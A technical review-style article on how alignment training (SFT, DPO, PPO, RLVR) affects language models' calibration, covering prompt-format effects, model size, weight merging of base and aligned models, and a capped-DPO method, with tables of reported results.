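Zhu and colleagues found that PPO after SFT did little further harm to LLaMA-7B's calibration. AlpacaFarm used the same base model and order of training, but there PPO made the model more confident. These findings are compatible because higher confidence increases ECE only to the extent that accuracy does not rise with it. Zhu and colleagues' PPO run was also light and started from an already overconfident model.

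In Zephyr, by contrast, SFT had left Mistral's calibration intact, so all the harm appeared during DPO. The damage seems to occur at whichever stage first pushes the answer probabilities far from those of the base model. If so, whether SFT or preference training causes the harm depends on the training recipe. A direct test would apply the same preference training to two copies of a model, one calibrated and one already overconfident.

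### Aligned models that do not begin with a letter

The aligned Llama models usually replied with a letter straight away, but newer ones often don't. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, found that the most probable first token from the aligned Llama-3.1-8B was a valid letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. They then started the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The table shows the effect on four aligned models. The calibration error in the table is a variant of ECE that adapts the bins to the data.

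| Model | Letter ranked first, before | Letter ranked first, after | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 0.246 | 0.213 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 0.187 | 0.167 |

Settling the format reduced the error in every case but never came close to removing it, as He and colleagues' account predicts. Even for Llama, much of the reduction may have come from higher accuracy, which rose from 63.1% to 68.4%. If confidence had stayed the same, that rise alone would have lowered the error by about 0.05.

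These results also show why dividing each letter's probability by the total for the four letters does not always separate uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about the format. The first token may not identify the format, since a reply that starts with "A" may go on to say "A possible answer could be C". Suppose the first-token probabilities are 0.10 for A, 0.02 for B, 0.06 for C and 0.02 for D, but 0.07 of A's probability belongs to such sentences. Dividing by the total gives A a confidence of 0.50. Among replies that begin with a choice, however, C is the most likely, at 0.06/0.13, or 0.46.

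### The same answer after different instructions

The effect of format is larger still for short free-text answers. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five aligned models on four question sets and changed only the text before each answer, then measured the average probability of the answer's tokens (a geometric mean). After the question alone, the average was 0.149, below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, which made the models look underconfident. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it was 0.732, above accuracy in all 20, so the same models looked overconfident.

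Most of the change came from telling the model to give only a short guess, with no other words, which raised the average from 0.185 to 0.562. One would expect this if a bare question leaves the model free to reply in a full sentence. With lettered options and a request for only a letter, changing the prompt moved ECE by less than 0.06 for four of the five models, and by 0.15 on MMLU for the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B.

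Kim and Kang also found that the original prompt raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.76. Format uncertainty could explain this too. If a full-sentence reply is likely for some questions and unlikely for others, $p(F \mid x)$ lowers confidence by a different factor for each question and changes how the answers rank. A measurement that leaves the format open can therefore understate a model's ability to discriminate as well as distort its calibration.

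### The chat template and the model's own answers

He and colleagues also presented their MMLU questions to the aligned models as a conversation. Without examples, the models were underconfident when they had to produce the letter directly and overconfident when the prompt supplied the bracket. Adding examples improved calibration in both cases, but only to the level of the plain prompt, so the conversational layout had made some of the overconfidence harder to see without removing it.

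*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six newer models with and without their official chat templates. The template raised ECE in all six, from 0.002 for Qwen3-4B to 0.049 for Llama 3.1 8B. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute part of the calibration problem to the conversational format itself. For letter probabilities, the format accounts for only about a sixth of the average increase in ECE over the base models.

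Who appears to have given the answer has a larger effect. In a second experiment, the same team showed each model a question with one of the four options as the answer, placed in either the model's own turn or the user's. They then asked the model whether the answer was correct and read the probability of "true", which measures how the model judges a finished answer rather than how likely it is to choose it. On average, this probability was 0.158 higher and ECE was 0.098 higher when the same answer appeared in the model's own turn. The difference in probability ranged from 0.070 for Qwen3-30B to 0.312 for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, it was 0.076.

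The team calls this an ownership bias and suggests that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is right. This makes some sense in ordinary use, because an answer the model chose is right more often than a random option. But here the researchers had put all four options in the model's turn, one after another, and three of them were wrong. A model's confidence in the four options should have totaled 100%. Across three ways of asking, the average total was 198% to 315% when the answers were in the model's own turn, and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's.

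Kim and Kang found a similar but weaker tendency when the model wasn't told who had written the answer. When a model had answered a question wrong, it stated 0.044 more confidence in its own wrong answer than in another model's. Some of the apparent ownership bias may therefore be agreement with an answer to which the model already assigns a high probability, but that cannot explain the difference between the two turns, because the answers were identical in both.

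## Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, and whether the harm shrinks with size

He et al. found a calibration gap between base and aligned Llama models at every size, but they showed the averages only in a chart. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, made the same comparison with newer models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and reported the values. They tested base models and the developers' own aligned versions, mainly on MMLU-Pro with five solved examples in the prompt. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so random guessing gets about 10% right.

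| Model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Aligned accuracy | Aligned ECE | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 0.07 | 14.2% | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 0.02 | 29.8% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 0.02 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 0.04 | 47.8% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 0.06 | 28.1% | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 0.04 | 32.8% | 0.47 | 0.43 |
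| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 0.06 | 43.1% | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The base models have a low ECE at every size, with no clear trend, much as Nakkiran and colleagues found for freely worded answers. Nearly all the differences between the aligned models therefore arose during alignment. After alignment, the larger Gemma models had a lower ECE than the smaller ones, whereas the smallest Qwen model had the lowest ECE in its family by a wide margin.

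### More right answers at the same confidence

Gemma's ECE could fall with size because the larger models are less confident or because they are more accurate. The table is enough to distinguish these explanations, at least roughly. By the earlier identity, mean confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE, and equals that sum if no bin is underconfident. The sums below are calculated from Hu and colleagues' results and do not appear in their paper. The last column divides each ECE by 1 minus accuracy, the maximum ECE for a model that is overconfident in every bin.

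| Aligned model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | ECE as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 77% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 79% |

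On this reading, the larger models are no less confident than the smaller ones. From 4B to 27B, Gemma's accuracy rises by 0.18 and its mean confidence by only about 0.02, so ECE falls by the difference, 0.16. From 1B to 4B, accuracy rises almost as much, but confidence rises with it, so ECE barely changes. Qwen's confidence rises with each increase in size. Between 1.5B and 3B it rises much faster than accuracy, so the 3B model is worse calibrated than the 1.5B model.

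Adding accuracy and ECE overestimates a model's mean confidence if the model is underconfident on some answers, but a direct measurement suggests that the error is small. Hu and colleagues plotted the mean confidence of the Gemma models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and report that alignment raised it from around 40% to over 90%. The sums on the same test are 37% to 42% for the base models from 4B up and 93% to 95% for the aligned ones.

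The base models' sums on MMLU-Pro are 0.30 at 4B, 0.45 at 12B and 0.53 at 27B. Alignment brought these three models, which had very different levels of uncertainty, to almost the same confidence. The formula for the RLHF optimum predicts this when the reward favours the top answer and the penalty is weak. ECE is then close to the model's error rate, so it is lower for larger models, which make fewer mistakes.

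Users still benefit from fewer confident mistakes. But they have little more reason to take a confidence of 0.95 literally from the 27B model than from a smaller one, since the 27B model answers fewer than half of this test's questions correctly.

### Easier and harder tests

If accuracy explains the trend, the trend should be weaker on tests where larger models get few more answers right. Hu and colleagues also tested the models on GPQA and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), 23 reasoning tasks on which earlier models had done worse than the average person. These are the results for the aligned models, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B added and again showing the sum of accuracy and ECE.

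| Aligned model | BBH accuracy | BBH ECE | Sum | GPQA accuracy | GPQA ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

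On BBH, Gemma's accuracy rises by 0.17 from 4B to 27B, and its ECE falls by the same amount. As Qwen gets larger, its accuracy rises by 0.07 and its ECE falls by 0.07. On GPQA, Gemma's accuracy rises by only 0.07 and its ECE falls by 0.05, so the 27B model is still nearly as miscalibrated as the 4B model.

Qwen's results on GPQA show the opposite pattern. The aligned 7B model is barely more accurate than the aligned 3B model but much more confident, so its ECE is 0.14 higher. Before alignment, the 7B model was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.13 against 0.18 for the 3B model. Alignment therefore raised ECE by 0.35 for the 7B model and 0.16 for the 3B model.

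### Other comparisons across sizes

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the calibration of many aligned models before applying a repair method. It reports that ECE fell steadily with size on MedMCQA, a test of medical exam questions, and cites Zhu and colleagues for the same trend. However, that earlier evidence came mostly from base models, and the paper's own results on other tests are less uniform.

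| Test | Family | Sizes | ECE of aligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Yi-1.5 | 6B, 9B, 34B | 0.247, 0.220, 0.162 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | 0.178, 0.129 |
| MathQA | Qwen2.5 | 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 0.358, 0.328, 0.222, 0.307 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 | 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 0.299, 0.472, 0.310, 0.462 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | 0.376, 0.425 |

The two MMLU series show the same trend as Gemma's. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, the trend reverses at the largest size, by too much to be chance, since repeated runs varied by less than 0.01. The TruthfulQA results show no benefit from size, but in that test, unlike the others, the model judges its own written answer, and confidence is the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked if the answer is correct. A larger model may choose better answers without getting better at judging whether they are correct.

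Luo and colleagues don't report accuracy alongside these figures, so we can't tell how much of the fall on MMLU comes from more correct answers. Their MMLU values are also averages over 57 subjects, some with few questions, and small samples inflate ECE.

Plaut and colleagues published an updated version of their study in 2025. It covers 15 aligned models, including five pairs that differ in size. The table gives the averages for these pairs over five multiple-choice tests.

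| Family | Sizes | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 7B, 40B | 0.29, 0.44 | 0.078, 0.151 | 0.53, 0.59 |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 70B | 0.40, 0.58 | 0.322, 0.322 | 0.57, 0.69 |
| Llama 3.0 | 8B, 70B | 0.59, 0.78 | 0.225, 0.224 | 0.71, 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | 0.63, 0.81 | 0.125, 0.092 | 0.73, 0.83 |
| Yi | 6B, 34B | 0.53, 0.70 | 0.195, 0.115 | 0.67, 0.64 |

Accuracy rises with size by 0.14 to 0.20 in every pair, but ECE falls clearly in only one pair, falls slightly in another, and rises in Falcon. The two Llama 2 models have the same ECE although the larger one is right far more often, which suggests that its confidence rose as much as its accuracy. Accuracy plus ECE is a less reliable estimate of mean confidence here, because it comes to 1.01 for the 70B Llama 3.0 model and 1.03 for GPT-4o, and a mean confidence cannot exceed 1. These models were probably underconfident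 on some answers, perhaps because Plaut and colleagues, like He and colleagues, did not divide each letter's probability by the total for the options.

Across all 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.07. Plaut and colleagues conclude that we should not expect chat models to become better calibrated as they become more capable. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 15 models, because the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.56 to 0.46. The estimate also depends heavily on the two Falcon models. Without them, the correlation in the published figures becomes −0.56. Falcon 7B has the lowest ECE of all the models because it does little better than guessing and has low confidence.

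Leaving models out after seeing the results is a poor basis for a firm claim. Plaut and colleagues also point out that three other models, Yi 34B and the two Llama 3.1 models, account for most of the slight downward trend they saw. A negative correlation would be unsurprising anyway because accuracy limits ECE, and nothing in the data suggests a further effect.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adds a little evidence about the smallest models. On one of its datasets, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 0.1 were substantially worse calibrated than most other models on nearly every measure. Two of the three are very small, but Mistral has seven billion parameters.

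### Size helps discrimination more reliably

The results for AUROC are much clearer than those for ECE. In four of the five pairs, the larger model's confidence was distinctly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The exception was Yi, whose larger model had a slightly lower AUROC even though its ECE was better. In Llama 3.0, ECE was the same for both models, but AUROC rose from 0.71 in the smaller model to 0.82 in the larger. Over all 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.81.

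Better discrimination is useful even when the probabilities are far too high. Plaut and colleagues let the models decline to answer when confidence fell below a threshold, which they chose using only 20 questions with known answers. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and declining earned nothing. Llama 3.1 8B's score per 100 questions rose from −11.5 to 18.0, and Llama 3.0 70B's rose from 35.2 to 46.5. GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes to begin with, gained only 1.5 points.

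So developers have good reason to expect a larger model's probabilities to be better for flagging doubtful answers, but not to expect them to be more accurate when used without adjustment.

### What else differs between a small model and a large one

None of these comparisons isolates parameter count, because developers may align each size differently and seldom publish enough detail for anyone to check.

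Comparisons at a fixed size show how much such choices can matter. In the tests by Plaut and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.0 8B are about equally accurate, but Llama 3.1 has an ECE of 0.125 and Llama 3.0 has an ECE of 0.225. The 70B versions differ by even more. Hu and colleagues report that the aligned Llama-3.1-8B has an ECE of 0.19 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B, although Qwen is more accurate. That gap of 0.26 is larger than the difference between Gemma's 1B and 27B models.

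Luo and colleagues provide a cleaner case because they tested three models from successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe, all built on the Llama-3.1-8B base. On MedMCQA, ECE was 0.149 after SFT, 0.251 after DPO, and 0.252 after the final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Preference training with DPO thus raised ECE by 0.10, whereas going from 8B to 70B in Llama 3 lowered it by 0.05 on MMLU. If a developer gave a small model only SFT and a large one SFT and DPO, the difference in training could easily hide or reverse an effect of size.

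Specialised training also affects calibration. On MathQA, a version of Qwen2.5-7B built for mathematics had an ECE of 0.152, less than half the general 7B model's and lower than the general 72B model's.

Distillation could produce a size trend by itself. Google used it to train Gemma 3, which means the models learned to imitate the output of a stronger model, the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives its answers a confidence of 0.95 but is right half the time, so its ECE is 0.45. A small student may copy the teacher's confidence better than its knowledge. If the student is also 0.95 confident but is right only 30% of the time, its ECE is 0.65. This would match Gemma's results from 4B up, where confidence is nearly constant and accuracy rises with size. But ordinary preference training with a weak penalty would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from these results which was responsible.

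The trend with model size also depends on the test, again because accuracy limits ECE. It is steepest on a test where the large model gets most questions right and the small one gets most wrong, and nearly flat on one where both models score high or both score near chance. A study that reports only one test can therefore find a strong effect of size or none.

A fairer comparison would apply one alignment recipe to base models of several sizes and compare questions on which the base models were equally confident. If a 4B and a 27B model both gave their top answer a probability of 0.55 before alignment, and alignment raised it to 0.95 in the 4B model but only 0.75 in the 27B model, that would be evidence that the larger model is less prone to overconfidence. The published averages cannot show this because they mix questions on which the models started with different levels of confidence.

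### Averaging the weights of base and aligned models

Hu and colleagues propose a simple way to undo part of the damage, called model merging. The base and aligned versions of a model have the same architecture, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. In its plainest form, merging takes an average of the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{aligned}}$$

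The result is the base model at $\lambda = 0$ and the aligned model at $\lambda = 1$. A weight of 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 in the aligned model becomes 0.25 at $\lambda = 0.5$. The team mainly used a variant that moves along an arc instead of a straight line, but the straight average gave almost the same results. Blending logits, as described earlier, requires running both models for every token, whereas a merged model is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original model. Merging also requires no training.

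These are the results on MMLU-Pro for an equal merge, $\lambda = 0.5$. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length.

| Model | Accuracy (base / aligned / merged) | ECE (aligned / merged) | IFEval (aligned / merged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 / 29.8 / 30.6% | 0.64 / 0.27 | 70 / 35% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 / 39.8 / 44.1% | 0.53 / 0.27 | 77 / 48% |
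| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 / 47.8 / 51.9% | 0.48 / 0.22 | 81 / 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 / 28.1 / 29.0% | 0.33 / 0.11 | 41 / 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 / 32.8 / 36.4% | 0.47 / 0.12 | 58 / 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 / 43.1 / 45.5% | 0.45 / 0.15 | 71 / 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 / 37.7 / 36.5% | 0.19 / 0.05 | 73 / 24% |

In six of the seven cases, the merged model is more accurate than both its parents, which changing the temperature could not achieve. Merging also removes a large part of the calibration error that alignment added, although the merged Gemma models remain far more overconfident than their base versions. For Gemma-3-12B, the merged models give more varied answers to open-ended prompts than the aligned model.

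An equal merge loses between a quarter and two thirds of the aligned model's score for following instructions (last column). Hu and colleagues describe the merged models as more accurate and better calibrated than the aligned models they were made from. That is true on the multiple-choice tests, but few people would want an assistant that follows instructions so much less reliably.

### Do the gains from merging grow with size?

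Hu and colleagues report that merging becomes more effective in larger models. For Gemma on MMLU-Pro, the best merge beats the aligned model's accuracy by about one percentage point at 4B and by more than four at 12B and 27B. Part of the gain at 12B and 27B comes from restoring accuracy lost in alignment. Compared with the better of the two models being merged, the gain still rises with size, from about 0.9 points at 4B to 1.9 at 12B and 2.5 at 27B.

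Qwen follows the pattern less closely. Its best merges beat the aligned model by about 1.4 points at 1.5B, 5.1 at 3B and 2.8 at 7B. The share of calibration recovered does not grow with size in either family. An equal merge removes 60%, 53% and 59% of the added ECE in the three Gemma models, from smallest to largest, and about 80% in Qwen at every size.

Size helps more clearly with how much instruction-following ability a model keeps after merging. At $\lambda = 0.8$, the 4B Gemma model keeps 71% of its aligned version's IFEval score, the 12B model 87% and the 27B model 94%. Qwen's share also rises, from 65% at 1.5B to 81% at 7B. The merged Gemma-3-27B is also 2.8 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro than the aligned version, and its ECE is 0.31 instead of 0.48.

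Hu and colleagues have no formal theory of why this happens, but they suggest that alignment pushes a model into a narrow region of weights where it is very confident, while the base model sits in a broader one. Fine-tuned networks often remain connected to their starting point by a path along which performance doesn't collapse, so averaging the weights can move the model out of the narrow region without destroying what it has learned. This explains why merging can work, but not why it works better in larger models. Alignment may change a large network less in proportion to its size, which would keep the average closer to both the base and aligned models. Consistent with this, accuracy varies more smoothly with $\lambda$ in the larger models, and the best $\lambda$ settles at around 0.4 to 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

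The team also tested values of $\lambda$ above 1, which go past the aligned model. For Gemma-3-12B, ECE on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.53 to 0.62 at $\lambda = 1.6$. Accuracy fell from 40% to 26%, so the sum of ECE and accuracy dropped from 0.93 to 0.88. Here too, the change in ECE reflects a change in accuracy rather than a rise in confidence.

### The safety cost

Merging also brings back some of the behaviour that alignment was meant to remove. Hu and colleagues measured this for two models with ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which a higher score means safer output.

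| Model | Base | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.8$ | $\lambda = 0.9$ | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.2 | 43.3 | 58.1 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.3 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 58.1 | 82.8 |

Even a merge with 90% of its weight on the aligned model lost about two thirds of Gemma's improvement over its base model, and all of Qwen's. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge changed much less, by at most about four points across all the merges.

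Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model and no merge is less safe than it. Their figures don't quite support the claim about safety, since every Qwen merge scored slightly below the base model on ToxiGen. The argument also applies mainly to misuse by people who could choose the base model anyway. It applies less to a company that deploys a merged model to customers, and the team calls for thorough safety testing before any such use.

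The usual checks might not reveal the problem. At $\lambda = 0.9$, Gemma-3-12B is more accurate than the aligned model on MMLU-Pro, is better calibrated, and scores within one point of it on IFEval. A developer who looked only at those three results would see an improvement and miss the 28-point drop in the ToxiGen score.

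## Near-certain errors in free-text factual answers

When a model is asked a free-text question, such as who directed a film, it has to produce the answer itself instead of choosing from a list. Software that uses the model's confidence to catch mistakes will miss any wrong answer that the model gives a high enough probability. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues counted such mistakes in five base models, from 7B to 14B parameters, and in the developers' aligned versions of them.

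The 22,267 questions came from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and places, and TriviaQA, a collection of questions by trivia enthusiasts. Each model produced its most probable token at every step, and a program compared the answer with a list of accepted names. Two annotators checked 500 of the high-confidence answers that the program had marked wrong and confirmed 493 as factual errors. In one typical case, the aligned Qwen3-8B gave the capital of Saskatchewan as Saskatoon instead of Regina, with a confidence of 0.987.

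### Confidence in an answer of several tokens

For an answer of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the team defined confidence as the geometric mean:

$$\bar{p} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The probability of the whole answer is the product inside the brackets, which is usually much lower. With a name, most of the uncertainty is in the first token, since the rest tends to follow from it. If a four-token name has probabilities of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, the model would produce it half the time, but the geometric mean is 0.84. If the model were right on half of such questions, its probabilities would be accurate, but the geometric mean would make it look overconfident by 0.34.

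Huang and colleagues treat an answer as near-certain if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. A three-token answer can meet this threshold with a whole-answer probability of only 0.86, and a 12-token answer with only 0.54. This overstates confidence, but a model may also divide its probability between "Lucas" and "George Lucas", which lowers the figure for either. A low ECE on this measure may therefore come partly from these two biases cancelling out. Comparing a base model with its aligned version is safer, provided their answers are similar in length and form.

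### Ten to 35 times as many

The table gives the number of near-certain answers and the share of them that were wrong, both calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Near-certain, base | Wrong | Near-certain, aligned | Wrong | ECE, base / aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 3.9% | 5,499 | 24.8% | 0.097 / 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 2.6% | 6,908 | 25.6% | 0.042 / 0.400 |
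| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,444 | 2.6% | 5,592 | 10.7% | 0.018 / 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 3.2% | 5,326 | 10.5% | 0.017 / 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 3.7% | 8,788 | 23.5% | 0.066 / 0.371 |

After alignment, near-certain errors rose from 38 to 596 in Llama-3.1-8B, about a 16-fold increase. Across the five pairs, the increase ranged from 10-fold to 35-fold. Llama's errors rose this much because it gave 3.9 times as many near-certain answers after alignment, and each was about four times as likely to be wrong. The higher error rate matters more to someone who acts only on near-certain answers. These answers were right at least 96% of the time in every base model, but only 74% to 90% of the time after alignment.

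Lower accuracy accounts for part of the 0.24 rise in ECE. Llama's accuracy fell from 55.3% to 45.6%, which by itself would add about 0.10 to the ECE of an overconfident model.

The exact increases in near-certain errors are uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the main results, Qwen3-8B's near-certain errors rise from 50 to 1,768 after alignment, and its accuracy falls by eight points. In a breakdown of the same model's results by question set, these errors rise from 92 to 924, and accuracy rises by about ten points on each set. Near-certain errors increase at least tenfold in both versions, but it is unclear whether alignment made the models less accurate.

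### The chat template and the weights

Huang and colleagues also prompted three aligned models without the chat template to find out how much of the increase came from it.

| Model | Base | Aligned, chat template | Aligned, bare prompt | Share of increase remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

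Without the template, the aligned models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many near-certain errors as the base models. (The paper's introduction gives a range of 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral.) But in two of the three models, most of the increase disappeared when the template was removed, as the last column, calculated from the team's counts, shows. This doesn't support the team's conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence.

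The prompts also differed in other ways. The base models' prompt contained two solved examples and an instruction to reply with only the name. The chat prompt kept the instruction, while the bare prompt consisted of "Q:", the question and "A:". In Kim and Kang's experiment, a similar instruction raised the geometric mean sharply. Removing it should therefore make near-certain answers rarer in any model, so the bare prompt probably understates how much alignment affects their frequency. Giving the aligned models the same prompt as the base models would be a better test.

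### From SFT to checkable rewards

The Tülu 3 recipe has a published model after each stage: SFT, DPO and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

| Stage | Near-certain answers, share of all questions | Near-certain errors | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8% | 63 | 4% |
| SFT | 14.4% | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 24.1% | 621 | 12% |
| RLVR | 28.5% | 852 | 13% |

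Answers averaged between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens at every stage, so answer length cannot explain the trend. The share of wrong answers among each stage's net additions to the near-certain group also rose, from about 12% for SFT to 17% for DPO and 24% for RLVR.

Luo and colleagues tested the same models on medical exam questions and found almost no change in ECE between DPO and RLVR. The two results are compatible because the tests were different, and because a count of near-certain errors depends only on the most confident answers, whereas ECE averages over all confidence levels.

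Huang and colleagues report an even sharper jump for Zephyr, from 13 near-certain errors after SFT to 655 after DPO. This comparison is much weaker because Zephyr's wrong answers also grew from an average of about 13 tokens to 41. A 41-token answer can have a geometric mean token probability of 0.95 but a total probability of just 0.12. The paper also uses the uncertainty of the first token, which does not depend on length. But when a model answers in full sentences, the first token is often a word like "The", so its uncertainty doesn't measure the model's uncertainty about the answer.

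Other work on RLVR supports the Tülu result. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that RLVR makes models overconfident in wrong answers, and they show mathematically that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict. If a model is right on 60% of a group of similar questions, the accuracy reward keeps pushing the probability of its best answer towards 1, while calibration requires it to stay at 0.6. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also finds that calibration gets worse under GRPO and related algorithms. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that rewarding correctness does not produce calibration, so developers have to train for it separately.

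### Where in the network the certainty appears

A language model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in Mistral-7B), and only the last one produces the logits. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, as if the network ended there, to show which tokens that layer would favour.

On near-certain answers from Mistral-7B, the gap between the top two logits stayed at 0.3 or less through layer 26 and then passed 4 within three layers. The answer's first token ranked first from layer 28 onward, on average, for wrong answers and from layer 27 for right ones. In the base model's few near-certain errors, the first token took the top rank at almost the same depth, so alignment doesn't seem to make this happen earlier. It does make the gap widen sharply in the late layers on many more questions that the model answers wrong.

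Another experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that the network's intermediate layers contain signs that a near-certain answer is wrong, contrary to their own conclusion that there are none. They trained simple linear classifiers on these layers to separate near-certain right answers from near-certain wrong ones. After ten epochs of DPO, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.77 at layer 16 and 0.79 at layer 24, about the same as without DPO, so information about whether an answer is reliable evidently survives DPO. The logit lens could miss this information because it interprets every layer with an output step trained for the last one.

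The correct answer itself is often harder to recover. When Mistral made near-certain errors on PopQA, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42. On TriviaQA, where the facts are better known, the median rank was 6.

### DPO with a cap on the margin

The DPO loss always rewards a wider margin between the preferred and rejected responses. Huang and colleagues propose a version that stops at a limit:

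$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\min(\beta\Delta,\; M)\big), \qquad M = M_0\, e^{-\gamma H / \ln |V|}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's distribution over the first token of the response, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and $M_0$ and $\gamma$ are settings. Once $\beta\Delta$ exceeds $M$, the loss is constant, so that pair no longer affects training. The limit $M$ is lower when the reference model is less certain.

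With the paper's main settings, $M_0 = 3.8$ and $\gamma = 1$, the cap is loose. At $\beta = 0.1$ it allows a margin of 38 if the reference model is certain, and about 28 for Mistral if the entropy is 3. By comparison, assuming a tenth of the labels are wrong limits the margin to about 22, and IPO stops at 5.

The team trained an aligned Mistral-7B on 3,000 preference pairs with ordinary and capped DPO.

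| Epochs | Near-certain errors, DPO / capped | Accuracy, DPO / capped | ECE, DPO / capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 / 1,591 | 47.6 / 47.6% | 0.282 / 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 / 1,612 | 46.8 / 47.5% | 0.324 / 0.291 |
| 8 | 2,409 / 1,559 | 43.8 / 47.6% | 0.391 / 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 / 1,480 | 42.9 / 47.6% | 0.410 / 0.363 |

After eight epochs, the capped version made 35% fewer near-certain errors. After one epoch, which is a more typical length for DPO, the reduction was 2%. The reduction was somewhat larger with other starting models, up to 11%, but the cap did not help Qwen3-8B. The cap mostly prevents the damage caused by training for too long.

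The cap also has little effect on average confidence. After ten epochs, the capped model's accuracy is 0.047 higher and its ECE 0.047 lower, so accuracy plus ECE is 0.839 for both models, and their mean confidence was probably about the same. The capped model's ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363 while its accuracy stayed the same, so it too became more overconfident, though its confidence reached the very top of the scale less often than the other model's.

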